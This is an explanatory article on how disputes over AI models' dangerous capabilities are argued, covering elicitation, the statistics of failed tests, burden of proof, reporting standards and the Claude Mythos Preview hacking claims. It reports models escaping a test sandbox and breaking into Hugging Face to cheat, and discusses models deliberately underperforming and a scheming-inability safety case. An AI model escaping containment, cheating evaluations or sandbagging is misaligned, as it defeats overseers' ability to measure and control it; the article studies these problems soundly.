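# Settling disputes over whether an AI model has dangerous capabilities

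## What a dangerous-capability claim says and how it can be disputed

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for what researchers call dangerous capabilities. These are abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping an untrained person make a pathogen, that could contribute to severe harm. A model has such a capability if it can do the task when someone prompts and equips it competently. Companies use the test results to decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with what protections, and some governments now run their own tests. People often disagree about the results. A company may announce that its new model can find and exploit flaws in widely used software, and outside researchers answer that cheaper models can do the same. Or a company may report that its model failed every test, and critics answer that the tests were too weak to find anything.

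### Ability, tendency, safeguards and harm

Some of these disputes involve several questions. The claim that a model "can break into corporate networks" may mean that it succeeds when a skilled user directs it, that it might do so unprompted, that ordinary customers could get this help despite the developer's safeguards, or that more companies will suffer break-ins as a result. Evidence for one of these claims can be useless for judging the others.

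*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) borrows a definition from philosophers, under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task when it "tried". Having a capability (competence) is therefore different from showing it on a given occasion (performance). A model that fails a test may lack the skill, or the testers may have prompted it badly, withheld a tool it needed or stopped too early. Elicitation means getting a model to perform at its best through prompts, tools, computing budget, repeated attempts or further training. Under-elicitation means testing a model so weakly that its score understates what it can do.

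A model may also have an ability and seldom use it. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model that knows how to instruct someone in making a bioweapon but refrains. Researchers call a model's tendency to use an ability its propensity, and it shifts with circumstances. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured whether models would use dangerous tools if they had them. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini scored 2.2% and 7.8% in standard tests, but propensity among such models rose as high as 59.3% under pressure and with the obvious signs of risk removed. One episode was evidence of both hacking skill and a propensity to use it in a way the operators had not intended. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal hacking test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained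 information that helped them cheat on the test. Carter Musheno recounts the episode in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

Safeguards are the refusals, filters and account checks that a developer puts around a model. They fail often enough that a refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the capability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors from companies, governments and universities, cites a competition that found over 60,000 exploits against the guardrails of 19 AI products. If a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it up) are public, users can remove most safeguards, and the dispute is then about what the model can do without them.

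Whether a model enables harm also depends on who uses it. Musheno pictures a ladder leading up to a gate, the point at which a given actor can feasibly cause a given harm. The rungs are resources such as staff, money, materials and equipment. A state laboratory starts with most of them, while a novice starts with few. A model may add rungs for both but bring only one of them to the gate. For example, it can explain uranium enrichment but can't supply a centrifuge. The added help is called uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with a model than with the other resources they already have. Researchers can measure it in trials with human volunteers, at some expense.

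### Proving that a model can, and that it cannot

"This model can take over a corporate network" is an existence claim, so one sound demonstration establishes it, however many other attempts failed. A demonstration may be unsound because a person did the hard part, the practice network lacked ordinary defences, or the solution was in the model's training data. Replication, an independent repeat of the test under the same conditions or with stated changes, deals with most of these worries. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if a procedure yields a false positive with probability ε, a reproduced success multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by 1/ε, or by 100 when the false-positive rate is 1%.

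"This model cannot take over a corporate network" is an inability claim, and it rests on failed attempts and the quality of those attempts. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that developers' early safety arguments would take this form. *Safety Cases* (2024) lists many assumptions behind such a claim, and a critic can dispute the claim by undermining any one of them. Testers must have thought of the strategies a real attacker would use, and must have designed stand-in tasks that any model capable of those strategies could do. The model must fail these tasks even after further training on them, and that training must reliably bring out any ability the model has. The model must also not acquire the ability later through learning or modification.

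The arithmetic of failed attempts is also less reassuring than it looks. Suppose a model makes 30 independent attempts on a practice network and fails every time. If its true success rate under those conditions is p, the chance of 30 straight failures is (1 − p)^30. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^30 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

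Zero successes in 30 attempts therefore still allows a true success rate of up to about 9.5%. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the formula for small drug trials in which no patient has a bad reaction, and warn against concluding from such a trial that the treatment is harmless. Lowering the bound below 10%, 1% and 0.1% takes 29, 299 and 2,995 attempts without a success, according to *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems. Rates well below 9.5% can matter a great deal. A model that succeeds 2% of the time will more likely than not fail 30 times in a row, but an attacker who can run it 200 times, and loses nothing by failing, has about a 98% chance of at least one success.

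All of this assumes that the attempts are independent, which they often are not. If the 30 attempts are ten rewordings of each of three tasks, and results for the same task have a correlation of 0.1, the standard correction that Kaur uses counts them as about 16 independent attempts, and the bound rises to roughly 17%. By this measure, an expert who sends a hundred probes, each based on the reply to the last, has run one trial. More important, the 9.5% applies only to the model version, prompts, tools, time limit and network used in the test. The true rate might be 40% with a better scaffold (the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to act over many steps), and the 30 failures would not rule that out. Medicine has the same problem, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers who see a report of "zero events" to ask how thorough the detection methods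 were.

Testers can measure how often their method brings out a capability by trying it on a reference model that definitely has it. Kaur asks for this check, called a positive control, but few developers publish the result. If a testing campaign succeeds on 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single failed campaign cuts the odds that a model is dangerous by a factor of nine. If it succeeds on 90% of both, a failure doesn't change those odds. Kaur accepts that clean results can be strong evidence. When the question is whether a model gives harmful output 1% of the time or half as often, a clean run of 520 prompts is stronger evidence than one harmful output. Failed attempts are weak evidence when the harm is rare, or when the claim is that no method would bring out an ability.

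Critics of a weak test sometimes treat its flaws as proof that the model has a dangerous capability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that gaps in testing create uncertainty but do not prove that a hidden dangerous capability exists. If a developer's tests were poor, the claim that the model lacks the capability is unsupported, but anyone who claims that the model has it still needs to demonstrate it.

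### Where the parties can disagree

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case (a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use) for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues spent about four person-months reviewing the safety case, an unusually close outside review of an inability claim. Their objections, published in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), concern almost every point where a capability dispute can arise.

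The most basic question is which system the testers examined. Developers save many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and versions under one name can differ in ability. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind's claim covered the language model alone or the model together with a scaffold, long-term memory and tools. A claim can also be disputed over the quality of the elicitation. The reviewers noted that DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming.

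Whether the test measures the hazard is a separate and usually harder question. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), the earlier edition of the research statement, distinguishes three problems: a test may pick up test-taking tricks, its results may not carry over to real use, or it may fail to capture the concept it is named for. Barrett and colleagues judged that DeepMind's results moderately supported the claim that the model lacked top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. They also doubted that severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024, for example, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines without any concealment.

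A dangerous-capability claim also depends on what the model is compared with. A model that writes a correct laboratory protocol adds little if a web search finds the same one, and even less for a trained virologist. CSIS proposes that testers ask what risk a model adds beyond the tools an actor already has. This is sensible, but the choice of baseline can determine the answer. For example, a developer that compares each release only with the previous one can report a small increase every time, even as the total increase becomes large.

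People who agree on the measurements may still disagree on whether a model has reached a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a company's rules or a law impose extra safeguards or duties. Thresholds often depend on words such as "substantially" or "severe". DeepMind's paper did not define severe harm, so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. The parties can also dispute what should happen when a model reaches a threshold. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence for governments, compares companies' rules. In the versions it compared, a "High" rating at Meta meant that the company would not release the model, while at OpenAI it meant that the model needed security controls and safeguards.

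*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends documenting the system version, the test environment, the task, the elicitation procedure, the criteria for success and the assumptions linking the result to a risk. Evaluation reports that did this would be easier to argue about, because readers could at least see which point they were disputing.

### Who has to prove it

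For rare or subtle abilities the evidence is usually inconclusive, so the outcome depends on which side has the burden of proof. A poorly tested model goes on sale if critics must prove danger, but if the developer must prove inability, the model may wait a very long time, since current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. Several developers took on the heavier burden of proving inability in 2025. According to Bengio and colleagues, they applied stronger safeguards as a precaution because they could not rule out that their new models had crossed a threshold. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, records a proposal that developers produce the baseline account of the risks and outside evaluators check, challenge or extend it with independent information.

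Who should bear the burden of proof depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A false alarm delays a useful product and may keep it from defenders, who need to find software flaws as much as attackers do. A missed danger can be irreversible, especially if the developer has published the weights, which nobody can recall. Kaur turns this into a rule. Let L be the harm from releasing a dangerous model divided by the harm from a needless delay. Release makes sense only when the odds of danger are no more than 1 to L. If a regulator sets L at 100 and starts from even odds, the tests must shift the odds a hundredfold. Distinguishing a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5% then takes 915 trials without harm, and distinguishing 0.01% from 0.005% takes 92,097. Two people can accept every test result and still disagree about release because they set L differently, and further testing will not settle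 that disagreement.

### Who gains from which answer

Almost everyone who knows enough to judge these claims has a financial, competitive or professional stake that could bias their judgment. A developer has an obvious reason to find its model harmless, because crossing a threshold can mean extra safeguards and delay, which can lose customers to a less cautious rival. It also has a less obvious reason to find its model dangerous. By announcing that a model is too good at hacking for general release, a developer also signals to customers and investors that the model is very good. It can use the danger to justify selling access to a select group, or to support regulation that smaller competitors would struggle to meet. A developer's warning may be accurate, but it doesn't necessarily go against the developer's interests, so it needs the same checking as a reassurance.

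Competitors gain by showing that a rival's model is unsafe, or that its celebrated ability is ordinary. Disclosure helps readers allow for this. The company Iterate.ai, which sells AI systems to businesses, ranked eleven other firms' systems in *IBIB* (2026), and its staff declared both that stake and the fact that readers cannot check results from a private set of test questions. Security vendors know a great deal about real attacks and sell protection against them, so alarm is good for business. (Kaur works at the research arm of one, APIsec.)

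Paid evaluators depend on developers for fees and often for access. Developers decide who may examine their models and how, and researchers who probe without permission risk losing access or facing legal threats, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that evaluators keep full editorial control and refuse any payment that depends on the result. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) goes further and recommends that companies pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluator.

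Disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts of interest, but political and ideological commitments are harder to identify. People campaigning to slow AI down can use frightening results, while opponents of regulation benefit when a test finds little danger. Governments are not neutral either. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test advanced models for states that regard AI as a strategic asset, and a state may prefer findings that foreign models, rather than domestic ones, are dangerous.

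In most cases the developer decides, using its own safety framework, a published set of rules on which capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Bengio and colleagues found that outside checks on whether companies follow them were still limited, and that in February 2026 there was no established pre-release mechanism for validating a developer's decision that a risk was acceptable.

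## The charge that developers test their models too weakly

Developers mostly test their own models and judge the results themselves, so outsiders suspect that they don't try very hard. In 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, published a detailed critique of the reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic release with their new models, often called model reports or system cards. He argued that the companies under-elicited their models' capabilities. He also argued that many of the reported scores were strong, and that the companies seldom explained why they considered models with such scores safe.

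### The evidence against three companies

His most striking example of weak elicitation concerns Anthropic. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 0.21 for its predecessor, Sonnet 3.6. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, had already measured 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks. The gap between METR's and Anthropic's scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic said its scores were not directly comparable with METR's but did not explain why. Google DeepMind at first gave its model a single attempt at its one test of AI research ability and reported about 0.15. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, it got about 0.72. OpenAI also allowed one attempt at such tasks, although a real user can usually try again.

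Reports from three developers illustrate the second charge. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. Its model o3 had done well on one of four biology tests and had matched or beaten human experts on the other three. OpenAI did not explain how those scores led to this conclusion, or which scores would have changed it. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous chemical and biological abilities, and supported this with six multiple-choice results and no human scores for comparison. Anthropic declared Claude Sonnet 4 below its threshold for bioweapons and repeatedly pointed out that it was less capable than Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic could not show was below the threshold. Sonnet 4 could be less capable than Opus 4 and still be dangerous.

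Anyone can check the second charge by reading the reports. The first charge concerns work that outsiders mostly cannot see, and Stein-Perlman admitted that he had cherry-picked his examples because public information did not allow a systematic analysis. His examples show that companies sometimes made weak attempts to elicit their models' capabilities, but not how often this happened or that any particular model had crossed a threshold.

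One reader of the critique replied that Sonnet 4 could already find unknown flaws in software, and that testers who could not get it to do so lacked skill. This existence claim had no public demonstration, because the flaws were still going through disclosure. Another reader defended high thresholds, arguing that current tests require little long-term memory or learning on the job, so a model might beat experts on them and still be of little use to a real attacker. That is a fair reason not to treat a strong score as proof of danger, but it doesn't justify the companies' reasoning. A test that is much easier than the real task can rule out a capability only if the model fails it.

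OpenAI had conceded the first charge in general terms. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, quote the statement in its o3 report that evaluations "represent a lower bound for potential capabilities". How far a model's true ability exceeds that bound depends on how well the testers elicited it.

### How testers bring out a model's best performance

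Testers begin by removing refusals, because a model that declines a task gets the same score as one that can't do it. They ask the developer for a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to decline harmful requests, and switch off the filters around it. It is safer to test the version with safeguards as well. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard, that models with safeguards sometimes outscore the versions without them, perhaps because the training that produces a helpful-only model damages other abilities.

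Next, testers work on the prompt, and may tell the model to plan ahead or break the task into parts. They also look for trivial causes of failure, such as an answer in the wrong format, a model that gives up early, or a marking scheme that rejects a correct answer in different units. A determined user would fix most of these quickly, so a score that includes them is a poor measure of the hazard.

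Testers then add tools, such as a command line or internet access, and build a scaffold, which may have several copies of the model criticise one another's work. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in late 2024 the best scaffolds raised average success on SWE-bench, a software engineering test, by almost 40% over the best model with a minimal scaffold. The gap later narrowed, though AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had become less useful or the test had become too easy.

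The testers must also decide how long to let the model work, usually by setting a limit in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. On long tasks they need software that replaces the model's earlier work with a summary, or the model will run out of room for new text. They choose how many attempts to allow and whether to tell the model when an answer is wrong. They can also train the model further on examples of the task. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that this training gives a more reliable upper bound on ability. It is especially important for models with public weights, since any user can train them the same way.

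AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as training with five to twenty times more computing power would have. The protocol is a checklist AISI wrote for its own staff. Researchers set a baseline, run a pilot study, keep test material from leaking into the data they use to tune their methods, and try out prompting techniques that might help. They look for glaring failures before trusting a low score, and they record both what worked and what didn't. This makes elicitation easier to repeat, but AISI calls the work "part science, part craft", and a checklist can't determine when to stop, because that depends on the attacker. A state's hackers might spend months building an elaborate scaffold, which a novice with a subscription is unlikely to do.

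Even if testers try hard, they may underestimate a model that deliberately underperforms. AISI found that models released up to October 2025 could sometimes do this when told to, but it had no evidence that they did so spontaneously.

### How two honest testers can report opposite results

Take again a model with a 2% chance of breaking into a practice network on each independent attempt. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.98^n:

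10 attempts: 1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18%

50 attempts: 1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%

A tester who makes ten attempts will probably report that the model cannot break in, and one who makes fifty will probably report that it can. If each runs their test once, there is about a 52% chance that the first sees no successes and the second sees at least one. Neither has made a mistake, and they can resolve the dispute by comparing how many attempts each made.

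Testers who make too few attempts can miss a capability. NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, reported in 2026 that the Chinese model Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, a tester who stopped after five attempts would have had a 59% chance of seeing no successes.

Researchers often report pass@k, which *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* defines as the proportion of tasks that a model solves at least once in k tries. Whether a large k is fair depends on whether the user can recognise a success. A hacker can tell when a break-in has worked, but a novice with fifty versions of a laboratory protocol may not know which one is right. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters on Humanity's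 Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in many subjects. Letting models answer repeatedly raised their scores by 9.3 percentage points when they got no feedback and by 25.2 points when they learned whether each answer was right. By this reasoning, DeepMind's 0.72 is a better guide than its 0.15, because a user can often check AI research work by running the code.

An average can also mislead. A model that scores 2% across fifty tasks may have a small chance of solving each one, or it may always solve one task and never solve the other forty-nine. More attempts would help greatly in the first case and not at all in the second, so a report should give results task by task.

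### What larger budgets reveal

Most of the recent evidence on elicitation concerns token budgets, and the largest effects are in hacking. AISI's practice network "The Last Ones", which Kimi K3 completed, would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that no model completed the network with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. When AISI ran seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on its practice networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. Getting this improvement took no special skill, and performance was still rising at the highest budget.

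*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by AISI and the security firm Irregular, found that about 8% of AISI's shorter hacking tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. These runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, the fifty attempts in the example above would cost about $500, which an ordinary criminal could easily afford. A developer that stops at 2 million tokens is therefore testing only what an attacker with unusually little money could do. AISI cautions that its samples were too small to give precise success rates, though large enough to show the trend.

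Budgets also affect estimates of how fast models are improving. A common measure is the time horizon, the length of task a model completes with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. AISI found that one recent model's horizon for hacking tasks, at 80% reliability, rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. For the best models, the estimate rose from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is rough, since AISI has only six tasks that take eight hours or more, and few human timings for them. But newer models consistently gained more from larger budgets than older ones did. So a developer that keeps the same budget from year to year to make its scores comparable will understate its newest models' abilities the most.

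Outside hacking the picture is mixed. McFadyen and colleagues, who work mainly at AISI, gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models much larger budgets than published tests usually allow:

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
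| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. The gains on the two programming tests are small partly because testers already give models large budgets there. HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam are both question-and-answer tests, yet with a budget hundreds of times larger, scores barely rose on one and rose sharply on the other. These results therefore don't establish whether the companies' biology question sets had the same problem.

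METR (2026) proposes that a plain score is good enough when extra spending hardly changes it, and that testers must otherwise take spending into account. A developer that claims its model lacks a dangerous capability should therefore measure how the model's score changes with the testing budget and publish the curve. A curve that levels off near zero is far better evidence than a single low score, but McFadyen and colleagues warn that a time limit or a cap on the number of steps can also flatten it.

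### What a report must contain

The STREAM standard, which McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025, lists the information readers need to check a developer's claims. It applies to question-and-answer and similar automated tests of chemical and biological ability. Its 28 criteria cover the threat a test relates to, how the testers built and graded it, how they elicited the model's abilities, the model's results, how those compare with human results, and how the results are interpreted. The drafters took comments from 23 experts, including some at AI companies. Each criterion has a minimum requirement and a fuller one, so a report can satisfy it wholly, partly or not at all.

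A report has to name the exact version of the model. AISI tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, and only the newer one completed both of AISI's practice networks. Readers also need to know the active safeguards, prompts, tools, scaffold, token budget and number of attempts, because otherwise they can't tell whether a poor result reflects the model's limits or an inadequate test.

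Sample size and error bars show how much of a score could be luck. Anthropic's report on Claude 4 included a private test of 33 questions about bioweapons. If a model gets 60% on a test of that length, and the questions are a random sample of those that matter, the 95% margin of error is about 17 points either way. A developer with a threshold of 70% could not be confident that the model was below it. With 300 questions, the margin would shrink to about 5.5 points. Running the same 33 questions many times reduces the noise in the model's answers but doesn't make up for having so few questions.

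Readers need a human baseline to interpret a model's score. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to DeepMind's results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, they found that the model had scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and about the same on the other three, though the experts had taken a harder version of one test. Example questions also help readers interpret a score. Without them, readers of Anthropic's report could not tell whether its 33 questions required a model to recall facts or to plan.

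Under STREAM, developers should also state which results would rule a capability in or out, and whether they decided this before running the test. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example in which science undergraduates score 60% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. A model that scores below 60% very probably lacks expert-level skill, while one that scores higher may or may not have it and needs further testing. Such a statement of what results would mean is almost exactly what Stein-Perlman found missing. The standard covers only the reporting, so a company could fully meet it with a candid account of a bad test. That account would still be useful, because critics could then say what was wrong with the test.

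In October 2025 Reed and colleagues compared the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM standard, which all three authors had helped to write. The reports came out before STREAM did, so the comparison did not test whether companies kept a promise to follow it. Reed and colleagues sent their assessments to the companies for comment. Of the 23 criteria they counted, at least one report fully met eight, and at least one partly met another eight. No report met the remaining seven. None gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or concrete conditions that would have changed the company's conclusion. The best-documented test in OpenAI's report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least in part. Anthropic's best met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's best met 5 of 19.

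Leaving out a detail about how a test was run can hide a model's progress. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggests no progress. OpenAI had used a version with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, the biosecurity group that made the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must pick out every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

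The companies' later reporting has only partly answered the charges. In March 2026 AISI wrote that some organisations now stated the token, time and cost limits of their tests, but not consistently, and in June McFadyen and colleagues still found that many evaluations gave a single score at one restrictive budget. A developer can avoid the problem of missing reasoning by assuming that its model has the dangerous capability and strengthening its safeguards, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. It then has to show that the safeguards work, rather than that strong scores are harmless. If a developer still declares a model to be below a threshold, the charge stands until the developer says what result would have changed its decision.

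### What outside testers need

Even a complete report leaves readers relying on the developer's own work. Outsiders can repeat the tests, but what they can conclude depends on their access to the model. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels, each combining access to the model, information about it, and time.

At the first level, testers can send prompts to the model, read its answers and reasoning, and switch off the filters. They also get helpful-only versions, earlier checkpoints, basic information about training and safeguards, and at least 20 business days. At the second level, they can also train the model on their own data, and they get details of how the company ran its tests and the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token. At the third, they also get access to the model's internal computations, the company's full test reports, a detailed breakdown of the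 training data, and more time.

The first level is often enough to show that a model can do something. Outsiders who want to confirm that a model can't do something have good reason to ask for the second, because further training can bring out abilities that prompts miss, and token probabilities let testers estimate success rates from fewer samples. In practice, outside testers have often had less than even the first level. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. A week is enough to find obvious problems, but seldom enough to build a new scaffold or rerun a failed test.

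Deeper access is risky because a dishonest tester could misuse a helpful-only model, and token probabilities can reveal details of a model's design to competitors. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers, issuing temporary accounts and using confidentiality agreements. They also think the second level of access is feasible today. Longer testing is harder to arrange. It can delay a release, and if the developer keeps changing the model in the meantime, the outsiders may test a version that nobody will use.

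Companies have promised little outside checking of their capability tests. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Anthropic (50%) and OpenAI (25%) scored highest on whether third parties would replicate capability tests, but both left outside involvement to their own discretion. All twelve companies scored 0% on a commitment to let outside testers write up their findings without interference. These scores measure written promises, and some companies do more than they promise. But discretion is least useful in a dispute, because a company can turn away the tester most likely to disagree with it, unless a rule on evaluators' independence prevents this.

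### The objection that disclosure spreads hazardous information

Developers can reply that a report detailed enough for outsiders to check fully would help people who want to misuse the model. Publishing a question about enhancing a pathogen along with a good answer would give readers instructions. A detailed account of how testers got past a model's refusals could help attackers do the same. Even saying that a model is good at one step of making a weapon may draw attention to that step.

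The objection applies to only a small part of the information that developers would report under STREAM. Nobody could use a model's version number, the number of questions in a test, the error bars, or the average score of a group of virologists to make a weapon. Several of the gaps that Reed and colleagues found involved harmless details like these, and a company could have filled some of them by copying figures from a test's original paper.

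McCaslin and colleagues propose redacting the dangerous details. Their sample question asks for a protocol to enhance a trait of a pathogen, but they black out the trait, the pathogen and most of the answer. A reader can still see that the test calls for detailed, multi-step laboratory planning. OpenAI published redacted questions like this in 2024, so the method is practical. Publishing a single example also carries little risk that the test will end up in later models' training data.

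Redaction works less well for elicitation, because the details a critic most needs may also help an attacker. In these cases STREAM lets a developer give the full account to an independent body, such as AISI, which then states publicly what it checked. Readers have to trust that body, and its statement is worth little if it saw only a summary or could not publish a disagreement. Some elicitation methods are also commercially valuable, and a developer may cite safety when it is protecting a trade secret. An independent body that has seen the full account can say whether the details are hazardous or only commercially sensitive.

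## Claude Mythos Preview and the dispute over its hacking ability

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it considered too good at hacking for general release. It gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software before models of similar ability became widely available. That month, part of the security industry accused Anthropic of exaggerating what the model could do, whereas critics usually accuse developers of understating their models' abilities. The restriction made little sense if cheap public models could already do the same work.

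### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic claimed that Claude Mythos Preview could find vulnerabilities, which are mistakes in software that an attacker could use, and exploit them by building attacks that work despite the software's defences. In Anthropic's technical account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that the model could do both in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. They said it had found thousands of serious zero-days, which are flaws that nobody had known about. They also said that Anthropic engineers with no security training had asked for an attack in the evening and had a working one by morning.

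Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, on turning flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the new model succeeded 181 times. The target lacked the browser's sandbox, a layer that confines an attack, so these exploits alone would not have taken over a real user's computer.

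Anthropic's own figures showed a smaller gain in finding flaws. In a private test, Anthropic ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 minor crashes and Mythos Preview caused 595, a little over twice as many. Mythos Preview also took full control of ten programs, while Opus 4.6 did not take full control of any. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Opus 4.6 had already found serious flaws "almost everywhere we looked". Critics who showed that older models could find flaws were therefore partly disputing a claim Anthropic had not made.

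Most of the later argument concerned two flaws that Anthropic described in detail. The first was a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. Its file-sharing server copied up to 400 bytes from a network message into a space that held 96, so an attacker could overwrite neighbouring memory and take over the machine. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview found this flaw and wrote the attack with no human help after the initial request. Another company had shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance.

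The second flaw, in OpenBSD, was 27 years old and harder to see. An attacker sends a message containing a sequence number about 2^31 away from the expected range. The subtraction that OpenBSD uses to compare such numbers then overflows, and the number registers as both below one limit and above another. OpenBSD deletes the only record in a list, tries to attach a new record to the deleted one, and crashes.

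Outsiders could check these two cases and a few others, but not the thousands of other flaws, because maintainers had fixed less than 1% of all the flaws and publishing details of the rest would have helped attackers. Anthropic paid security contractors to review 198 of the model's reports, and their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases. Carlini and colleagues projected that if this agreement held for the remaining reports, the model had found more than a thousand additional critical flaws. But the 198 were not a random sample, because Anthropic sent the contractors the findings that looked most severe.

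### What the hashes could prove

Carlini and colleagues admitted that the secrecy made some claims hard to verify, and they published 15 cryptographic hashes as a partial remedy. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string, in this case 224 bits long. Changing one character of the document produces a completely different string. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct the document from the string, or write a second document that produces the same string.

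Anthropic wrote a report on a flaw but published only the report's hash, so attackers could learn nothing about the flaw from it. Once the maintainers have fixed the flaw, Anthropic can publish the report, and anyone can compute its hash and compare it with the one published on 7 April. If the two match, Anthropic had that exact report on that date. The company promised to release each report within 135 days of notifying the affected maintainers. For flaws it had disclosed to them by 7 April, that deadline fell no later than 20 August 2026.

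Until a file is released, its hash shows only that the file exists, and as Carlini and colleagues pointed out, the file could be empty. Even after the release, the hash doesn't show whether a person helped, how many attempts failed, or whether an older model would have found the same flaw. The 15 documents also cover very few of the claimed findings, and some of them overlap, with a report and an attack for the same flaw. Anthropic could also have published a hash of its complete list of claimed findings. It could not then have quietly dropped the mistaken ones, and readers could eventually have worked out what share were real.

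### Small models and the two showcase flaws

Within two days AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, had tried the two flaws on much cheaper models. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, described the test in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. He gave eight models the function containing each flaw, explained what the surrounding program did, and asked them to assess the code. All eight found the FreeBSD flaw, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens. Only one fully recovered the OpenBSD flaw, although Fort had told the models to consider what happens when sequence numbers wrap around. Another declared the OpenBSD code secure.

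Fort's test showed that small models can recognise the FreeBSD flaw when someone shows them where to look. Fort said they would do no better in an unguided search and could do worse, but people who cited the test often left this out. He also asked the models how they would fit an attack of over 1,000 bytes into the 304 bytes available. None proposed splitting it across several network requests, as Mythos Preview had. Some suggested other methods, which Fort did not test.

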